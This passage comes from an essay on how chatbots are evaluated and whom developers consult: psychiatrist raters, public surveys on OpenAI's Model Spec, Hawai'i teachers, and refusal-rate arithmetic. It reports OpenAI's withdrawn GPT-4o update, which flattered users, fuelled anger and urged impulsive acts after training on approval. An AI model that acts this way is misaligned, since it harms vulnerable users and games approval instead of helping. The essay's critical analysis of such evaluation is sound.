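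A larger panel of raters would help less than it seems. If other psychiatrists differed as much as these three, averaging ratings from about 16 of them would raise the reliability for boundaries to 0.60, which researchers usually call good. The average would be stable but would still depend on how many of the 16 wanted an explicit reminder.

The study has clear limits. The three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and each rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. The researchers also explain the harm scales confusingly. They say every scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but interpret the strictest psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether people who have been suicidal would agree with any of the three psychiatrists.

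### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

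The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The experts' concerns were closer to the truth than the A/B test results, but the experts had not diagnosed the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, yet no tester explicitly flagged it in this update, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The users had not judged the update safe either, because nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had recorded whether they gave replies a thumbs-up, which of two replies they preferred and how much they used the model. Someone who is furious with her brother may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side, then regret the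 message it encouraged her to send, and the rating won't reflect that regret. User feedback after the release helped persuade OpenAI to change course.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal for the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If a developer trains a model to win approval and then tests it by measuring approval, the model may score well whether or not its behaviour is good.

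An experienced tester's vague impression should count for more when the measurements leave out the harm the tester may be noticing. OpenAI compared approval, which was only a stand-in for what mattered. In the hospital case, the controlled comparison deserved more weight than nurses' impressions of false alerts because Kaiser's researchers compared deaths, which everyone wanted to prevent.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes give testers' doubts more influence, but the company has not published how many testers had doubts or how strongly users preferred the new version, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning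 was clear enough that OpenAI should have acted on it.

### How developers have asked the public

If experts disagree and users' approval is unreliable, a developer could ask the public what it wants. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Researchers merged similar proposals and trained a test model on the result. About half of the public's list overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic later added a principle about disability to the rules for its commercial models, but the company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

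OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants did not have to read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

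The public and the language model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if it counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would have agreed with the participants half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that training on human preferences had influenced the language model, so it may have interpreted the Spec in the way people would like.

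Researchers used the disagreements to draft changes to OpenAI's Model Spec. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The researchers used language models to check draft changes against participants' rankings and written reasons. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

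OpenAI had a reason not to simply adopt participants' preferences. Participants had compared replies to one prompt at a time, and a reply that seems harmless in a single conversation may be dangerous if a campaign can produce millions of versions, each written to persuade a particular voter. This justifies correcting for what participants were not asked to consider. But OpenAI could also have told participants about the danger and asked them again, as the National Academies' method of alternating analysis and deliberation would require.

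OpenAI also kept the final say over later versions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, so people still need a public document to debate. It says that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final text. Members of the public can send feedback but can't block a change.

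In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The division of power stayed much the same. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

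Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The revision does address what went wrong with GPT-4o, by warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI counted these as guidance on style, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. Deciding what counts as style therefore means deciding some questions of value.

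Few people would reject any of the five values, but Mowshowitz points out that they often conflict. Two psychiatrists who value both care and honesty can still disagree about whether a chatbot should interrupt a suicidal user to say it is not a professional. A survey about values in general would miss this disagreement, so OpenAI was right to ask people about particular replies.

### What teachers in Hawai'i noticed

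A developer that wants to consult affected people also has to find out which of them can recognise a given harm. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers use chatbots to prepare lessons. These teachers are frontline staff because they decide what to do with the output, but their pupils bear most of the consequences of a mistake. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu. Half of the educators had already come across biased output. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had confused two tales about the demigod Maui.

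The researchers showed the teachers some examples, including a maths puzzle in which three children pick pineapples. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations had played a role in the colonisation of Hawai'i. Some participants in one workshop saw no bias in it. People in the same workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they were unlikely to notice that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. In another workshop, a Native Hawaiian participant predicted that many new teachers from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice".

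All 22 teachers worked in the schools the chatbots were meant to serve, but not all of them knew enough to judge Hawaiian content. Collins and Evans would put those who did on the technical side of the discussion, because they had specialist knowledge as well as a stake. A developer that consulted "teachers in Hawai'i" without asking what they knew could easily conclude that the pineapple puzzle was fine.

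The puzzle also has a mathematical fault, because its numbers imply that one of the children picked 4.8 pineapples. A tester unfamiliar with Hawai'i could find this fault by solving the puzzle, but would be unlikely to object to the use of pineapples.

People with relevant experience may also need help to use it. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people look for harmful biases in an image generator. The participants found more when they thought about their own lives, for example by trying places they had lived or jobs they knew well, but most didn't do this without encouragement. The researchers built a tool that helps people compare images, see what others have found and report problems. Over three weeks, 45 people used it, and developers who saw their reports considered them useful.

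The workshops in Hawai'i show why an average across all teachers would be a poor measure of cultural harm. Of several thousand teachers, only a few hundred might be able to tell that the picture of the stamp is wrong, and an evaluator who averaged the ratings would treat their knowledge as a minority opinion. The workshops can't show how often teachers would catch mistakes in ordinary use, because Zhao and colleagues chose examples they already considered problematic.

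### Asking before the target is fixed

Developers should ask affected people what a model ought to achieve before training or testing it. A patient group warned about the liver score's five-year limit before the scheme began, but the planners kept the limit. OpenAI also chose an imperfect target when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. People who had used a chatbot during a crisis might have told the company that the replies they liked at the time didn't always help them. Once the model existed, people surveyed could only choose between the kinds of reply it produced.

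Consulting the people affected by a general-purpose model may seem impossible because they include almost everyone. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A survey of 1,000 typical users would not solve this problem. If 1% of users turn to the chatbot in a crisis, the survey would include about ten of them, too few for a reliable result.

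Consulting people about one use at a time is more practical. A developer could ask former psychiatric patients about replies to people in distress, Native Hawaiian teachers about Hawaiian stories, and benefit claimants about advice on claims. Each group could help write the criteria for a good reply as well as rate replies. OpenAI let participants in its 2025 survey write some criteria of their own, but it chose the prompts and admits that this shaped the feedback.

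Developers don't always know in advance how people will use a model. OpenAI says that deeply personal advice was not a primary focus when it released the sycophantic update, because people had not used ChatGPT for this as much even a year earlier. So a developer has to do more than consult people once before launch. It also has to watch for new uses and consult the people involved while it can still change what it is training the model to do.

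### Thresholds and the people an average hides

Police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the custody database because of bias and then lowered it again in private. Evaluators of chatbots also have to choose thresholds, such as how many bad replies a model may give and still pass. Developers should publish these thresholds before they see the results, with the reasons for them and the names of the people or teams who set them.

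The likely number of failures should accompany the pass mark. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They give figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm in a benchmark, and the subject came up in about one in 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. Then

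failure rate = (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011

or roughly one in 90,000. If a chatbot with this failure rate had 500 million users who each asked it one question a week, it would fail about 5,500 times a week. The same model looks very safe at 97.8% and much less safe at 5,500 failures. Neither figure settles what is acceptable, but someone who has been suicidal will find it easier to discuss the second.

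This calculation also counts every refusal as a success. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues worried about replies so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. An evaluator would need to count such replies separately, and affected people could help decide how bad they are compared with a dangerous answer.

Evaluators should also report results for exposed groups separately, as in the laboratory test that found a 9.9% false positive rate for Black women. An overall figure can hide even severe harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 people try an updated chatbot and 100 of them are in distress. If 20% of the distressed users and 60% of the others prefer the update, 59.6% of all users will prefer it, and the developer would hardly notice the difference from 60%.

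Breaking down approval ratings by user group would still have missed the harm if distressed users liked the flattery too. The developer would need to ask these users later what they had done and whether the conversation had helped. It would also have to find them without secretly inferring people's mental health from their chats, for instance by recruiting volunteers who have been through a crisis. This takes more work than counting ratings, so it makes sense to start with the uses where a bad reply could do the most damage.

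A developer can publish how many failures it accepts, and who decided this, without explaining how to cause one. This weakens the argument that publishing thresholds could help people evade a model's safeguards, though publishing exact test questions could have that effect. The Dutch government made a similar argument for keeping SyRI's risk models secret.

### Allowing the answer "not for this use"

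Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to any version of Smart Check, and no measure of accuracy could reflect that objection. Chatbot evaluations can miss the same kind of objection. If someone ranks four chatbot replies to a suicidal teenager, the ranking shows which reply she thinks is best, but not whether she thinks a chatbot should be counselling teenagers at all. Evaluators should ask raters this directly and report the answers with the ratings.

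Such an objection to a general-purpose model can be much narrower than a call to withdraw it. Fourteen of the 22 educators in Hawai'i had used AI to write lesson plans. Participants also wanted pupils to learn about Hawaiian culture in other ways, such as talking to elders or hearing stories traditionally passed on by word of mouth. A school could therefore use a chatbot to write a marking guide but not to retell those stories. The developer could support this by having the model display a warning that it is unreliable on Hawaiian culture, along with suggestions for local sources.

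A restriction like this can hurt the people who would have benefited from the use. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may drive away users who depend on easily available support because they can't afford a therapist. Psychiatrists whose own patients have access to care may underestimate this loss. Before ruling out a use, a developer should consult the people who would lose it and compare the chatbot with what they would otherwise have, which is a hotline for some and nothing for others.

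A "not for this use" restriction is also harder to enforce with a chatbot than with a welfare algorithm. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, nobody could use it on an application. If a developer tells its model not to act as a therapist, many users will still describe their problems to it, and the model will have to respond somehow. The developer can remove features that encourage this use, but it still has to test how the model responds.

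### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's expert testers could raise doubts about an update to GPT-4o, but the company could release it anyway. The West Midlands ethics committee had a similar role, since the chief constable could ignore its advice. An advisory role may be reasonable, as long as everyone knows beforehand that it is advisory. A developer should state who can delay a release, who can overrule them and whether the reasons will be public. An outsider can't work out whom to hold responsible from a statement like "Staff from across the company approve changes".

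Giving the public more power over chatbots carries the risk that most users will want something harmful. The GPT-4o update shows that many people may like a model that harms some of them. Survey respondents might also favour rules that let a majority have a chatbot insult a minority. The Model Spec already separates firm limits, which users can't change, from defaults such as tone, which they can. A public panel could decide some defaults and advise on firm limits.

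Under this arrangement, the developer can avoid losing a vote by calling any awkward question a safety limit. If it rejects a public proposal on those grounds, it should therefore explain the specific danger and give the panel a chance to respond. The explanation about mass political persuasion is a good start because outsiders can examine the evidence for it, which they can't do when the developer says only that a proposal is "not feasible".

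Lay judgment adds little on some technical dangers. A representative panel can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and it would be reckless to let the panel overrule microbiologists who had found that they would work. But the specialists' finding doesn't settle how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release the model. People who have never used a chatbot would be exposed to that risk, so by the argument from consent they should have a say in it. A vote among users would leave them out, and a legislature may be better suited than a company's panel to make the decision.

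Panels can also be captured. A company that chooses the members, pays them and writes their briefing can usually get the answer it wants, and an organised campaign may be able to fill the seats with its supporters. Drawing members at random from people with relevant experience would make both harder, as would letting them call their own witnesses and add their own test cases. Replacing members regularly would stop them from growing too close to the company, but it would also remove them just as they had learned enough to challenge its experts. The AIDS activists needed years of study before researchers took some of them seriously. A panel could keep a few experienced members and replace the rest each year.

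Even a community that agrees it should control an audit may not agree on how. In Hawai'i, participants in one workshop wanted state education officials to oversee a shared database of problematic AI output. Another group wanted no government or political involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced teachers could flag output they are unsure about and pass it to someone with more cultural knowledge. That would help settle whether a picture of a bamboo stamp is accurate, but not who should appoint that person. A developer that picked one of the three groups' plans would be taking sides in a local dispute.

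### Users who can leave

A chatbot user who dislikes its answers can often stop using it or try another company's, but a benefit claimant can't choose a different welfare office. This weakens chatbot users' claim to a say over ordinary features. For example, developers don't need to consult a panel about how many exclamation marks a chatbot uses, because people who dislike them can change the settings or leave. The difference is also a reason to prioritise consultation about welfare and policing systems over most disputes about a chatbot's personality.

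But people leave only if they notice that something is wrong. A user whose chatbot agrees with everything she says may be delighted with it while it encourages her to stop taking her medication. A chatbot can also affect people who never chose it, such as the brother who receives an angry message it helped to write, or the pupils whose teacher uses a garbled version of a Hawaiian story.

If the people a chatbot hurts or offends stop using it, their ratings disappear from later tests, and average approval may rise even though the model has not improved. A developer could partly correct for this by asking a random sample of former users why they left.

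Users can also lose the ability to leave without any change to the model. A welfare office may put a commercial chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, and claimants can ignore it while they can still telephone a caseworker. If the office closes the telephone line, they have to rely on the chatbot for information about their income. An evaluation that treated them as customers who could go elsewhere would then be out of date, and the office should consult them before closing the line.
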